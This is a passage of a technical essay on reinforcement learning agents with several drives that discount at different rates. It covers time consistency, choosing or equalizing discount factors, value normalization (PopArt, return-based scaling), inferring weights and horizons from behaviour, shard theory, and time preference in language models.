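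*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) explains why the policy settles down. Each action that is suboptimal for the most patient drive, the one with the highest discount factor γ_max, reduces that drive's value by at least some minimum loss. At step n, the value that another drive with discount factor γ can gain or lose has shrunk by a factor of (γ/γ_max)ⁿ relative to that loss. Once the combined value at stake for the other drives is smaller than the minimum loss, an optimal policy takes only actions that are optimal for the most patient drive.

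In the example, the work drive loses at least 0.3 in value from any mistake, and the play drive never loses more than 1. The method therefore guarantees that the agent works from step 3 on, counting from 0, although it actually starts at step 1. The patient drive can take much longer to gain control when its mistakes lose little value. If it has γ = 0.99 and its smallest mistake loses 0.019, as a wrong step does five steps from a goal, a drive with γ = 0.9 that can lose up to 1 could still affect the agent's choices for about 42 steps.

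An explicit weight can delay the takeover but can't prevent it. Even if the play drive's starting weight were 100 times the work drive's, the agent would play for only nine steps before working forever.

The impatient drives can still influence the agent's choice, because several actions may be equally good for the most patient drive. The next most patient drive then breaks the tie, and any remaining ties pass down the order. From step N on, the agent therefore ranks its drives strictly by patience. With infinitely many states or actions, mistakes can be arbitrarily small, so this argument may not give a finite N.

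*Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) extends the result to some infinite mixtures of exponential discount functions. The extension does not cover hyperbolic discounting, because hyperbolic functions eventually decline more slowly than any exponential.

Feinberg and Shwartz's *Mixed Criteria* turns a sum with several discount factors into a standard problem by adding time to the state. In Carmon's version, the new problem uses the highest discount factor, γ_max, and multiplies each drive's reward at step n by (γ/γ_max)ⁿ, where γ is that drive's own discount factor. Pitis doesn't cite this earlier work, but derives the same weights from conditions on rational preference if γ_c is the highest discount factor.

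Feinberg and Shwartz also warn that there may be no optimal policy if one reward is discounted and another is measured only by its long-run average. Suppose the play drive keeps γ = 0.5, and the work drive is measured only by its average reward per step. Playing for n steps and then working forever gives 1 − 0.5ⁿ from play and the full average of 0.3 from work. One more step of play always raises the total, but playing forever loses the 0.3, so there is no best time to stop.

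### Groups with unequal patience

The same problem arises in economics when people with different discount factors make decisions together. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a household with two members, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. The household can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Adding the two members' discounted utilities gives 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, so the household chooses today. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so it chooses the later option.

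Their general result covers people who discount exponentially, have well-behaved utility functions and share at least part of their consumption. If their discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either follow one person's preferences or be time-inconsistent. The result doesn't depend on lotteries, so rejecting the expected-utility condition wouldn't avoid it. A weighted sum of utilities is also present-biased, so the group favors the earlier of two rewards more strongly when it is immediate than when both are delayed.

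Jackson and Yariv suggest that one person with several motives could be inconsistent for the same reason. In their experiments, subjects made choices on behalf of people with different discount factors. About three quarters of the subjects were present-biased, and less than 2% were time-consistent.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes an extra requirement. They separate three properties:

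- **Time consistency:** the group doesn't reverse its plans as time passes.
- **Time invariance:** the group ranks possible futures in the same way at every date.
- **Stationarity:** at any one date, the group's preference between two options stays the same if both move later.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group whose members have different discount factors can't have stationary preferences unless one person decides, so it must give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so their groups must be time inconsistent unless one person decides. Without that assumption, a group can be time consistent and still give every member some weight.

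Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of exponentially discounted utilities is time-consistent only if each person's weight is proportional to their starting weight times their discount factor raised to the number of elapsed periods. Pitis later derived the same rule for drives.

They also offer an interpretation in which the weights stay constant. If people care about their discounted utility over their whole lives, including the past, constant weights lead to the same choices. Millner and Heal find consistency more compelling when the same group decides throughout, and invariance more plausible when each generation decides for itself. An agent's drives resemble a fixed group, since they usually stay the same throughout a run. But a drive, unlike a person, has no claim to a good life overall, so the case for counting from the first step is weaker for an agent.

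Unequal rates can also represent uncertainty about a single rate. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) considers a planner who doesn't know what return capital will earn in the distant future. Such a planner should discount the most distant effects at the lowest possible rate. According to Freeman, Groom and Pizer, the UK and France have adopted discount rates that decline as the delay grows.

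Changing the weights is easy to justify when the discount factors represent uncertainty. Suppose 0.5 and 0.9 are two guesses about the agent's chance of surviving each step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the lower guess by 0.5/0.9, the same factor that the rule for drives uses. The agent changes its weights because it has learned something about the world, and its later choices agree with its original plan. When work and play are separate drives, the passage of time provides no such evidence, so the same change needs another justification.

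The most patient party can also come to dominate through saving. In a 1980 model by the economist Robert Becker, households differ in patience and can't borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital. The others still receive their wages, whereas an impatient drive under the time-consistent weights eventually affects only the choices that leave every more patient drive indifferent.

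## Is it neutral to give every drive the same horizon?

A designer who doesn't want the drives' weights to change over time can give every drive the same discount factor, γ. The other way to equalize horizons is to keep each drive's own γ and multiply its Q-values by a constant that offsets the effect of its horizon.

Imposing a common γ can reverse a drive's own preference between a small reward now and a larger one later. Multiplying the drive's values by a positive constant preserves that preference, because it scales both options' values equally, and changes only how much the preference counts against the preferences of other drives.

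### What a common discount factor changes

If a designer moves the patient drive from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.9, the value of a reward of 1 that lies fifty steps ahead drops from 0.605 to 0.005. The reward at fifty steps must then be above 194, rather than 1.65, to outweigh an immediate reward of 1. A larger explicit weight on the drive can't correct this, because it would multiply the immediate reward too.

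Raising the impatient drive's discount factor to γ = 0.99 also makes distant rewards count far more for that drive and weakens its pull toward nearby goals.

The designer also has to pick the common γ, and that choice favors some drives over others. A reward five steps away is worth 115 times as much as an equal reward fifty steps away at γ = 0.9, but only 1.6 times as much at γ = 0.99. A low common γ therefore favors a drive whose rewards come soon, such as feeding, over one whose rewards come late, such as digging a burrow.

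In the work-and-play example, any common γ makes constant play the best plan, because playing brings 0.5 per step and working brings 0.3.

### The case for a common discount factor

When all the drives share one γ, the agent's plans stay consistent, and its summed Q-values are exact if all the modules evaluate the same policy. Two equal rewards at the same delay also count equally, whichever drives they belong to.

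Pitis notes that earlier reinforcement learning work on merging tasks assumed equal time preferences without justification. He also asks whether there is an "objective" time preference that every drive should have. A shared time preference would remove the conflict between drives, but he leaves the question open.

On the survival reading of γ, discounting represents only the risk that the agent stops running, so all its drives face the same risk and should share one γ. This argument is weaker when the drives represent people. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, who may not be equally patient. A single γ would then override the preferences of at least one of them.

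### The discount factor as part of the task

A common γ looks less neutral if the discount factor helps define what the agent is supposed to do. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) separates the environment, which determines what happens after each action, from the task, which includes the rewards and the discounting. Several tasks can share one environment and have different discount factors. In White's formulation, γ can also change from one transition to the next, and setting it to 0 at a transition makes the agent ignore everything after it.

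White demonstrates this with a taxi that must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination on a small grid. Each step costs 1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off, and turning costs a little extra, especially with the passenger on board. The discount factor is 0.99 everywhere except at the pickup:

- With γ = 0.1 at the pickup, the taxi approaches the passenger from a direction that saves turns later. The trip has a total reward of −7.7, the best possible.
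- With γ = 0 at the pickup, the taxi minimizes turns only on the way to the passenger and makes more of them afterward. The total is −8.

In a third version, the discount factor is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup location with the passenger on board, not only at the moment of pickup. The taxi then keeps driving back to that location and never delivers the passenger, because each visit cuts off the penalties for the remaining journey.

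The rewards and the map are the same in all three versions, so changing only the discounting is enough to change what the agent learns to do. But White compares the first two routes by total reward, which doesn't depend on the discounting. The example therefore also shows that a designer can use γ as a means to a separately defined goal.

### The discount factor as a learning aid

Many designers use γ only in this second way. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) reports that most applications aim for a high undiscounted total reward. In many simulated robot tasks, episodes last 1,000 steps, but the usual γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of only 100 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 would make the horizon match the episode length, but this rarely works well. Tang and colleagues suggest that noisier estimates or shrinking action gaps may be the reason.

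Planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can even produce a policy that does better over the true horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* for agents that estimate a model of the environment from data and then plan with it. Planning further ahead uses the estimated model more times, so the model's errors have more chances to distort the plan.

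*POMRL* (2022) builds on this result and defines the best planning horizon as the one that loses the least return under the true discount factor. In its experiments, the best horizon grew longer as the agent had more data or relied more on correct prior knowledge of the environment.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what lowering γ does to the learning process. For a family of standard methods, it has exactly the same effect as keeping the higher γ and penalizing large value estimates. If the true discount factor is γ_e and the learner uses a lower γ, the penalty for a state with estimated value V is

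(γ_e − γ)/(2γ) × V²

For the two procedures to match exactly, the designer must also multiply the rewards by γ_e/γ and the learning rate by γ/γ_e. Lowering the discount factor from γ_e = 0.99 to γ = 0.9 is therefore the same as adding a penalty of 0.05V², multiplying the rewards by 1.1 and multiplying the learning rate by 0.91. With a steady reward of 1, both procedures give a value of 10, while the true value is 100.

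Amit and colleagues tested the effect of a lower γ on 1,000 randomly generated grid problems with a true γ of 0.99. When data was scarce, a lower γ made the estimates much more accurate, and an ordinary penalty on the size of the learner's parameters gave a similar improvement. Both methods worked better when the data covered the states evenly. They also worked better when the agent moved slowly between parts of the state space, which made a short sample less representative.

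Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them by their undiscounted reward. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values were generally better with less data. Results varied widely between robots, and the researchers recommend searching for the best γ for each environment and amount of data.

These findings don't support one γ for all drives, because one module's horizon may need more shortening than another's. In the rabbit's world, a module that tracked the positions of both the food and the wolf would have 25 times as many states as the food module, so the same experience would give it much less data per state.

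Drives can also differ in how much a short horizon harms them. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) identify properties of a problem that limit this harm when the model is accurate, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. Some of these properties depend only on the rewards, so the same change in γ can harm two drives in the same environment by different amounts.

If a designer lowers γ for only one drive in a summing agent to reduce estimation error, the balance between drives also changes.

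The designer can avoid this by learning at a short horizon and then correcting the result. Romoff and colleagues' TD(Δ) does this with separate value estimates. Tang and colleagues start from the short-horizon value and add corrections, each calculated from the one before. For a steady reward of 1, the value at γ = 0.9 is 10. The corrections are 9, 8.1, 7.3 and so on, and the total approaches 100, the value at γ = 0.99. Noise limits how many corrections are useful. In a small test with sampled data, the error fell over the first few corrections and then rose slightly.

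### Four ways to make two drives count equally

The second operation keeps both discount factors and multiplies one drive's values by a constant. The constant depends on what the designer wants to make equal. The original calculations below fix the weight of the impatient drive (γ = 0.9) at 1 and give the weight that the patient drive (γ = 0.99) needs under four standards of equality.

If the designer wants equal immediate rewards to count equally, the weight is 1, because discounting doesn't affect an immediate reward.

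If equal steady streams should have equal returns, the weight is (1−0.99)/(1−0.9) = 0.1.

A weight of √(1−0.99²)/√(1−0.9²), or 0.32, gives the returns the same standard deviation if the rewards vary independently from step to step.

If a recoverable wrong step five steps from a goal should have the same action gap for both drives, the weight is the ratio of the two drives' gaps, 0.112/0.019, or 5.9.

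The highest of these weights is 59 times the lowest. The last four columns of the table give the patient drive's action gap divided by the impatient drive's, after applying each weight:

| Standard of equality | Weight | Reward now | Reward in 50 steps | Lasting change | Wrong step, goal 5 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards | 1 | 1 | 117 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Steady streams | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 | 1 | 0.017 |
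| Spread of returns | 0.32 | 0.32 | 38 | 3.2 | 0.055 |
| Recoverable wrong step | 5.9 | 5.9 | 700 | 59 | 1 |

Three of the four standards each make the drives equal for one kind of consequence and leave them unequal for the other three. The fourth, equalizing the spread of returns, doesn't make them equal for any of the four kinds.

The choice of standard can also change what the agent does. Suppose going north gives the impatient drive a reward of 0.5 now, and going east gives the patient drive a reward of 1 after ten steps, which is worth 0.90 after discounting. The agent goes east if the patient drive's weight is 1 or 5.9, and north if it is 0.1 or 0.32.

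### Scaling by 1−γ

The steady-stream standard is the easiest to apply, because the designer only has to multiply each drive's values by 1−γ. The result is a weighted average of the drive's future rewards, with weights that sum to 1. In the two-drive example, the returns of 10 and 5 become 0.1 and 0.5, the same as the rewards at each step.

The patient drive's average covers a much longer period, however. After scaling, a reward of 1 that is t steps away is worth 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ to the impatient drive and 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ to the patient drive. The ratio of the patient drive's value to the impatient drive's is

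0.1 × 1.1ᵗ

which reaches 1 when t is about 24.2. Scaling by 1−γ therefore favors the impatient drive for rewards up to 24 steps away and the patient drive for rewards farther away. Without scaling, the patient drive's value is at least as high at every delay.

For recoverable wrong steps, scaling extends the impatient drive's advantage from goals up to 23 steps away to goals up to 47 steps away.

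If the agent takes the action preferred by the module with the highest Q-value, multiplying each module's Q-values by its own 1−γ removes the advantage that a drive with a longer horizon gets just from adding up a steady reward for longer. If the agent instead sums the modules' Q-values, that advantage matters only when the choice of action affects the whole stream of reward.

### PopArt

Some methods measure the scale of the values during training instead of calculating it from γ. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced one called PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It was meant to replace the common practice of clipping game rewards to the range from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping makes a ghost worth 1,600 points count the same as any other reward.

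PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learner's targets, the numbers that its value estimates should match. For each new target, the algorithm

1. updates μ and σ;
2. adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions on the ordinary scale don't change;
3. subtracts μ from the target, divides the result by σ and trains the network to predict it.

For example, if μ is 10 and σ is 2, a value of 12 corresponds to a normalized output of 1. If σ rises to 4, the second step changes the output to 0.5, which still represents 12.

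PopArt therefore doesn't change the balance between drives in an agent that adds their values on the ordinary scale, apart from any effect on how accurately the agent learns each value. It changes the balance directly only if the agent uses the normalized outputs instead.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) used normalized values to train a policy. One agent learned 57 Atari games, with a separate μ and σ for each game, so games with large returns no longer dominated the policy's updates. Normalization raised the agent's median score from 60% to 111% of the human level when rewards were clipped, and from 0.3% to 107% when they were not.

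This is strong evidence that normalization can help one network learn several tasks. But the games compete only for the network's capacity, and the agent never has to give up points in one game to score in another. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to balance drives that favor different actions in the same state.

Normalizing by σ comes closest to equalizing the spread of returns. The patient drive's weight would be about 0.32 if rewards vary independently, and closer to 0.1 if they stay high or low for long periods.

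The weight also depends on how the learner calculates its targets. Suppose each target is one actual reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, and the rewards are pure noise. Once the learner's estimates have converged to the same value for every state, only the reward makes the targets vary. Then σ is the same for any γ, and the weight is 1.

Normalizing by spread also gives rare events more weight. If the rabbit receives a reward of −1 when a wolf appears and 0 otherwise, and the wolf appears at random on 1% of steps, the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the wolf appears on 0.01% of steps, the standard deviation is about 0.01, so each encounter counts ten times as much after normalization. An agent that learned to avoid the wolf would therefore increase the wolf drive's weight.

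### Return-based scaling

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, rescale the learner's errors, the differences between its targets and its present estimates, instead of the targets themselves. The algorithm divides each error by σ, where

σ² = variance of the rewards + variance of γ × average squared return

Although γ is usually a constant, it has a variance here because Schaul and colleagues count it as 0 on the last step of each episode, when nothing follows. With 1,000-step episodes, its variance is just under 0.001. The formula approximates how much the errors vary early in training, before the learner has accurate values.

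This σ can match two standards, depending on the task. In a task that never ends, the variance of γ is 0, so if the average squared return is finite, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Two drives with the same rewards then have the same σ whatever their horizons, as under the immediate-reward standard. If episodes last 1,000 steps and every step brings a reward of 1, the variance of the rewards is 0 and only the formula's second term remains. σ is then about 0.28 at γ = 0.9 and 2.9 at γ = 0.99, a ratio that matches the steady-stream standard.

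Schaul and colleagues think that dividing by the horizon, 1/(1−γ), is too cautious. The largest possible error grows with the horizon, but typical errors are often much smaller. They estimate that when rewards have no particular order, the spread of returns grows only with the square root of the horizon.

The rescaling method was tested on an agent with ten value heads that shared one network, covering five discount factors (0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1), each with clipped and unclipped rewards. Without rescaling, the size of the training loss typically varied about a hundredfold across discount factors. With rescaling, all the heads learned more accurate values, and those with low discount factors improved most. Overall scores on 57 Atari games rose sharply, although the experiment had only one run per game. An agent with a single head scored about the same with or without rescaling.

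PopArt did almost as well overall with ten heads, but its median score was much lower. It can also be unstable, because its statistics follow recent data. In Asterix, the score counter resets at one million points, which the agent receives as a penalty of one million. PopArt's scale jumped and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling, which uses statistics from all past data, remained stable.

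Long horizons can therefore dominate a shared network during training, and equalizing the errors helps. But the agent followed one head for a whole game and never added the heads' outputs together, so the experiment doesn't test how to weight drives in a single choice. Schaul and colleagues rescale errors partly to keep the values on their original scale for agents that combine them later.

A designer who divided the values themselves by this σ could change the balance between drives for no good reason. Suppose a drive with γ = 0.99 has random rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in episodes of exactly 1,000 steps. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the drive's preferences between actions, because every policy gains the same amount. But σ would rise from about 1.0 to about 3.1, which would cut the drive's influence to about a third.

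### The average-reward limit

Another candidate for a neutral measure is each drive's average reward per step over an endless run. A drive's value multiplied by 1−γ approaches this average as γ approaches 1. With this measure, the designer doesn't have to choose a γ, and the drives' averages add up exactly as long as they are all computed for the same policy.

The limit also gives some support to scaling by 1−γ. Over a long run, each unit of reward adds 1 to the value of the state where the agent receives it, γ to the state before that, γ² to the one before that, and so on, which totals 1/(1−γ). If the designer scales a drive's values by 1−γ and averages them over the states the agent visits, the result is the drive's average reward, whatever its γ. But this equality holds for the run as a whole, and the drives' action gaps can still be very different in any single choice.

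Every finite problem has a threshold for γ above which the best discounted policy also has the highest average reward, according to a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell that Amit and colleagues cite. How close this threshold is to 1 depends on the problem.

A reward that comes only once doesn't change the average over an endless run. The average is 0 whether the agent reaches a single goal after five steps or after fifty, so a drive with one such goal has no influence.

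When a goal keeps returning, a wrong step delays every later reward as well. Suppose a goal worth 1 is five steps away and comes back every ten steps. A two-step delay then creates a gap of 0.172 at γ = 0.9 and 0.198 at γ = 0.99, and the gap approaches 0.2 as γ approaches 1. To equalize the gaps, the patient drive would need a weight of 0.87, compared with 5.9 when the goal appears only once, so the weight that equalizes the effect of a wrong step depends heavily on whether the goal returns.

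Small penalties can also be hard to detect over a very long horizon. White notes that a constant γ corresponds to an average-reward goal and should in theory lead the taxi to the best route. In practice, numerical imprecision hid the small penalties for turning, and the taxi learned a worse route.

### Should any standard be the default?

None of these standards is a good default for every agent, because each makes the drives equal for one kind of consequence, and the kind at stake changes from one choice to the next. A designer who knows which kind matters most can justify the weight that matches it. For example, the steady-stream standard suits an agent that chooses between permanent changes, but it gives the patient drive very little influence over nearby rewards.

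The best reply is that a designer can't avoid a default, because leaving the values unscaled already applies the immediate-reward standard. A common γ at least gives exact sums and consistent plans, and the designer can still represent a drive's urgency in other ways.

For example, suppose all drives have γ = 0.99, but any food the rabbit hasn't reached has a 9.1% chance of disappearing at each step. A meal t steps away is then worth (0.99 × 0.909)ᵗ, or about 0.9ᵗ, to the food drive. The drive is as urgent as it would be with γ = 0.9, but the sums remain exact and the agent has no reason to abandon its plans.

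This makes a common γ a good starting point when drives differ only in the risks to their rewards. It doesn't help when the food is reliable and the designer wants the food drive to give later meals less weight. Adding a false risk would make that drive's estimates wrong, and removing it would make the drive more patient than the designer intended. If Alice and Bob disagree about how long to wait for a reward that both know is certain, a common γ favors whoever's patience is closer to it.

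## Can a drive's horizon be told from its weight by watching behaviour?

A designer has to know the horizons before equalizing them. In an agent built from modules, the designer can read the discount factors in the code. For a person, or for a network with no labeled modules, an observer has only the observed choices as evidence.

A reward of 1 that arrives after t steps adds wγᵗ to a summing agent's total, where w is the drive's explicit weight. If every reward the observer sees is ten steps away, a drive with w = 1 and γ = 0.9 adds 0.349, and so does a drive with w = 0.386 and γ = 0.99. A strong drive with a short horizon and a weak drive with a long one then lead to the same choices. The observer can distinguish them only by seeing choices that involve rewards at other delays. At fifty steps, the first adds 0.005 and the second 0.234.

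### Reading the weight and the horizon from a line

Suppose the observer offers the agent a reward for one drive or a reward for the other, both after t steps, and adjusts the sizes until the agent is indifferent. The sizes at that point give the ratio of the drives' influence. Its logarithm is

ln(w₁γ₁ᵗ / w₂γ₂ᵗ) = ln(w₁/w₂) + t × ln(γ₁/γ₂)

This is a straight line when plotted against t. The intercept gives the ratio of the weights, and the slope gives the ratio of the discount factors.

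For example, suppose that at five steps a patient drive's reward counts 0.403 times as much as an equal reward for an impatient drive, and at twenty steps it counts 1.682 times as much. The logarithms are −0.910 and 0.520, so the slope is 1.430/15 = 0.0953 and the ratio of discount factors is e^0.0953 = 1.1. The intercept is −0.910 − 5 × 0.0953 = −1.386, so the patient drive's weight is e^−1.386 = 0.25 times the other's. An observer who watched only at twenty steps would have concluded that the patient drive had the larger weight.

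The slope depends only on the ratio of the two discount factors, and 0.99 and 0.9 have the same ratio as 0.88 and 0.8. To find either factor alone, the observer needs choices between rewards for the same drive. If the agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and 2.87 after ten steps, then γ¹⁰ = 1/2.87 and γ is about 0.9. The drive's weight cancels because it multiplies both rewards. But no choice can separate a drive's weight from the size of its rewards, because doubling either has the same effect.

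The delays also have to be far apart. Suppose the first reading is 10% too high and the second 10% too low. With delays of five and twenty steps, the estimated ratio of discount factors is 1.09, close to the true value. With delays of five and seven steps, it is 0.995, and the estimate no longer shows the difference in horizon.

### What breaks the line

A line can be drawn through any two points, so the observer needs a measurement at a third delay to test the model.

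If the drives discount hyperbolically, the line curves. Take two drives with equal weights that discount by 1/(1+0.05t) and 1/(1+0.5t). The first counts 4 times as much as the second at ten steps and 7.4 times as much at fifty. The intercept of a straight line through those two points implies a weight ratio of 3.4, when the true ratio is 1. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that most methods for inferring rewards from behavior assume exponential discounting. The few earlier papers that allowed hyperbolic discounting didn't formally work out which rewards the data could identify.

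Rewards that always come together are another problem. If water always lies beside food, an observer can infer only the sum of the two drives' influence from the agent's choices. Even after watching choices at many different delays, the observer couldn't tell which drive had the longer horizon.

A module the observer doesn't know about can make another drive's horizon look shorter than it is. Suppose the rabbit also avoids open ground and must cross more of it to reach distant meals. An observer who knows only about food and wolves would see the rabbit favour nearby meals and conclude that the food drive discounts future meals steeply.

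Navigation adds a complication because most steps only bring a goal nearer or take it farther away. The difference in value between a right step and a wrong one is wγᵈ(1−γ²), which adds a constant, ln[(1−γ₁²)/(1−γ₂²)], to the line without changing its slope. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, an observer who left out this constant would underestimate the patient drive's relative weight almost tenfold.

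### Inferring rewards when the horizon is unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to recover an agent's rewards from its behavior, and some of this work uses differences in horizon as a source of information. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers two agents that have the same reward and choose with some randomness, but differ in their discount factors or environments. Under a condition that usually holds, their behavior determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for the case where only the discount factors differ.

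Both results require the observer to know the discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, drop that requirement and find that many more rewards can fit the same behavior. For one standard method, they prove that if the discount factors are wrong, either no reward explains the experts' choices or exactly one does (up to a constant), and that one may be false. In their experiments with more than two experts, though, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit.

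These are several agents with one reward, whereas a modular agent has several rewards, each of which may have its own horizon.

### Estimating modules from a simulated walker

Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, applied the idea to modules. Their simulated walker had one module each for following a sidewalk, approaching targets and avoiding obstacles. It summed the modules' Q-values and chose actions with softmax probabilities. The algorithm estimated the three modules' weights, which add up to 1, from the walker's path. They ran 100 simulations for each setting of the weights, and the typical error was below 0.15 for almost every setting.

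The algorithm estimated only the weights, not the horizons. It started from each module's Q-values for a reward of 1, which already depend on a discount factor, and scaled them. If those Q-values had been computed with the wrong γ, the estimated weights would have been wrong too. In the worked example above, an observer who assumed equal discount factors and watched at twenty steps would estimate the weight ratio as 1.68 instead of 0.25.

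### Estimating modules from people walking

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, estimated each module's weight and discount factor from human behaviour. Twenty-five undergraduates wore headsets and walked through a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 meters, with a path on the floor, blue spheres as targets and red cubes as obstacles. They were told to follow the path only, to follow it and avoid the obstacles, to follow it and collect the targets, or to do all three. Each person completed four trials under each instruction. Nobody earned money, but a fanfare or a buzzer sounded when they hit an object relevant to their instructions.

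The model gives an object at distance d the value rγᵈ, where r combines the reward and the weight. It adds up the values of all objects and turns the totals for 16 directions into softmax probabilities. The researchers fitted r and γ for each module to three of a person's trials and predicted the fourth, which had a new layout. The average estimates with all three tasks active were:

| Module | r (adds up to 1) | γ | Effective horizon |
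|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the path | 0.398 | 0.936 | 15.6 cells |
| Collect targets | 0.180 | 0.768 | 4.3 cells |
| Avoid obstacles | 0.422 | 0.679 | 3.1 cells |

The last column is an original calculation that treats one unit of distance as one cell of the model's grid (0.57 meters, or about one stride). The path and the obstacles have nearly equal rewards but very different reach. By the wrong-step formula, an obstacle has a larger action gap than a single path point when both are up to five cells away, and a smaller one at six or more.

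Zhang and colleagues measured fit by the average angle between the predicted direction and the person's actual direction. Random predictions would give an average of 90 degrees.

| Model | Path only | Path, obstacles | Path, targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single learner, fixed γ | 53.9° | 53.4° | 59.9° | 51.1° |
| Modules, γ = 0.1 for all | 31.7° | 39.4° | 36.2° | 41.4° |
| Modules, γ = 0.5 for all | 21.5° | 36.0° | 34.2° | 39.1° |
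| Modules, γ = 0.99 for all | 18.2° | 27.6° | 28.6° | 31.6° |
| Modules, fitted γ, equal rewards | 17.7° | 27.7° | 30.0° | 29.8° |
| Modules, fitted γ and r | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |

Every modular model beats the single learner by a wide margin, so the case for modules looks strong, but the evidence for separate horizons is weaker. In the first two tasks, the models that fit only r, only γ or both differ by at most about half a degree, which is less than two standard errors. The full model, which fits both, does better when there are targets to collect. The model with γ = 0.99 also failed a second test, because the number of objects it hit didn't change with the instructions as it did for people. But no rival model fitted a single shared γ to the data. A shared value of 0.8, say, might have closed much of the remaining gap, so the comparison can't show that people need a separate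 horizon for each task.

In simulations, the algorithm recovered the true r and γ accurately when it had enough data. Each human trial supplied only about 100 decisions, and the researchers don't report how much a change in r could offset a change in γ. Estimates from the two-part tasks closely predicted those for the full task, for example 0.773 against 0.768 for the targets' γ. This suggests that the estimates reflect something stable about each task. It is weaker evidence that the fit separated r from γ correctly, since a consistent error in separating them would probably recur in rooms with similar distances.

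### Can a network without modules have drives?

Most trained networks have no labeled modules, but they may still contain something like drives. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they called shards, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. When a friend's smile triggers a reward in the brain, learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit. Those thoughts then affect decisions in similar situations.

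*Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview by David Udell, extends the idea to reinforcement learners in general and aims to explain how rewards during training shape the values they learn. Shard theory is a research program, and its account of how values form is still mostly conjecture.

A drive in a modular agent has a discount factor because a designer gave it one. Training a single network usually applies one γ to the whole reward and doesn't assign a separate γ to each shard, so it is unclear what a shard's horizon would be.

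A drive's horizon could mean how far back learning assigns credit. With γ = 0.9, a reward barely strengthens a choice made fifty steps earlier. This limits which habits can form, but the limit is the same for every shard.

It could also mean how fast a shard's influence on behavior falls with delay, which is what the line measures. But that influence can fade with distance for reasons unrelated to discounting. Suppose the sight of fruit triggers a shard, and the chance of noticing the fruit halves with every five steps of distance. The shard's average influence is then multiplied by 0.87 with each step, as it would be for a drive with γ = 0.87. An experimenter could tell the two apart by making distant fruit easier to see. If the apparent horizon grew, the trigger was responsible. The same doubt applies to the walking study, where people may not have attended to distant obstacles.

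A third meaning is how far ahead a shard's influence on planning extends. Far-sighted values might gain influence over short-sighted ones through such planning. Suppose the agent can give up 0.5 reward now to avoid a situation, twenty steps away, in which a short-sighted habit would make it lose 1. Avoiding that loss is worth 0.82 now at γ = 0.99 but only 0.12 at γ = 0.9, so only a far-sighted shard would favor the precaution. If the agent repeatedly avoids the situations that trigger a habit, the habit is practiced and reinforced less. People show a similar preference when they would gladly get rid of a craving for food or revenge but keep an ambition.

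The argument holds only if the far-sighted influence wins the earlier choice and the agent predicts its own habits well enough to avoid them. Short-sighted habits are also rewarded sooner and perhaps more often, which could strengthen them faster than planning weakens them.

*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) accepts that context matters in learning, as it does in conditioning, but argues that shard theory leaves out top-down influences that could make human values less local. Planning may be one of these influences. If so, values might end up as a few general aims instead of many triggered habits, and there would be fewer separate horizons to measure. Settling this would take an experiment that tracks several learned influences in one network as its planning improves.

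### Time preference in language models

Researchers have measured time preference in language models more directly by asking the models to choose between sums of money, usually a smaller sum sooner or a larger one later. In the terms used here, that is a choice within one drive, so it can reveal discounting but not how heavily a model weights money against anything else.

Results conflict on whether models have a stable time preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a hyperbolic discount curve closely fits GPT-4o's choices, and that as models get larger, hyperbolic curves fit better and exponential ones fit worse. The main analysis excluded models with inconsistent curves, so this trend applies only to the consistent ones. The paper also infers that larger models care considerably about the future, but a hyperbolic shape alone doesn't imply that, since a steep hyperbola can leave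 a reward with 8% of its value after a year.

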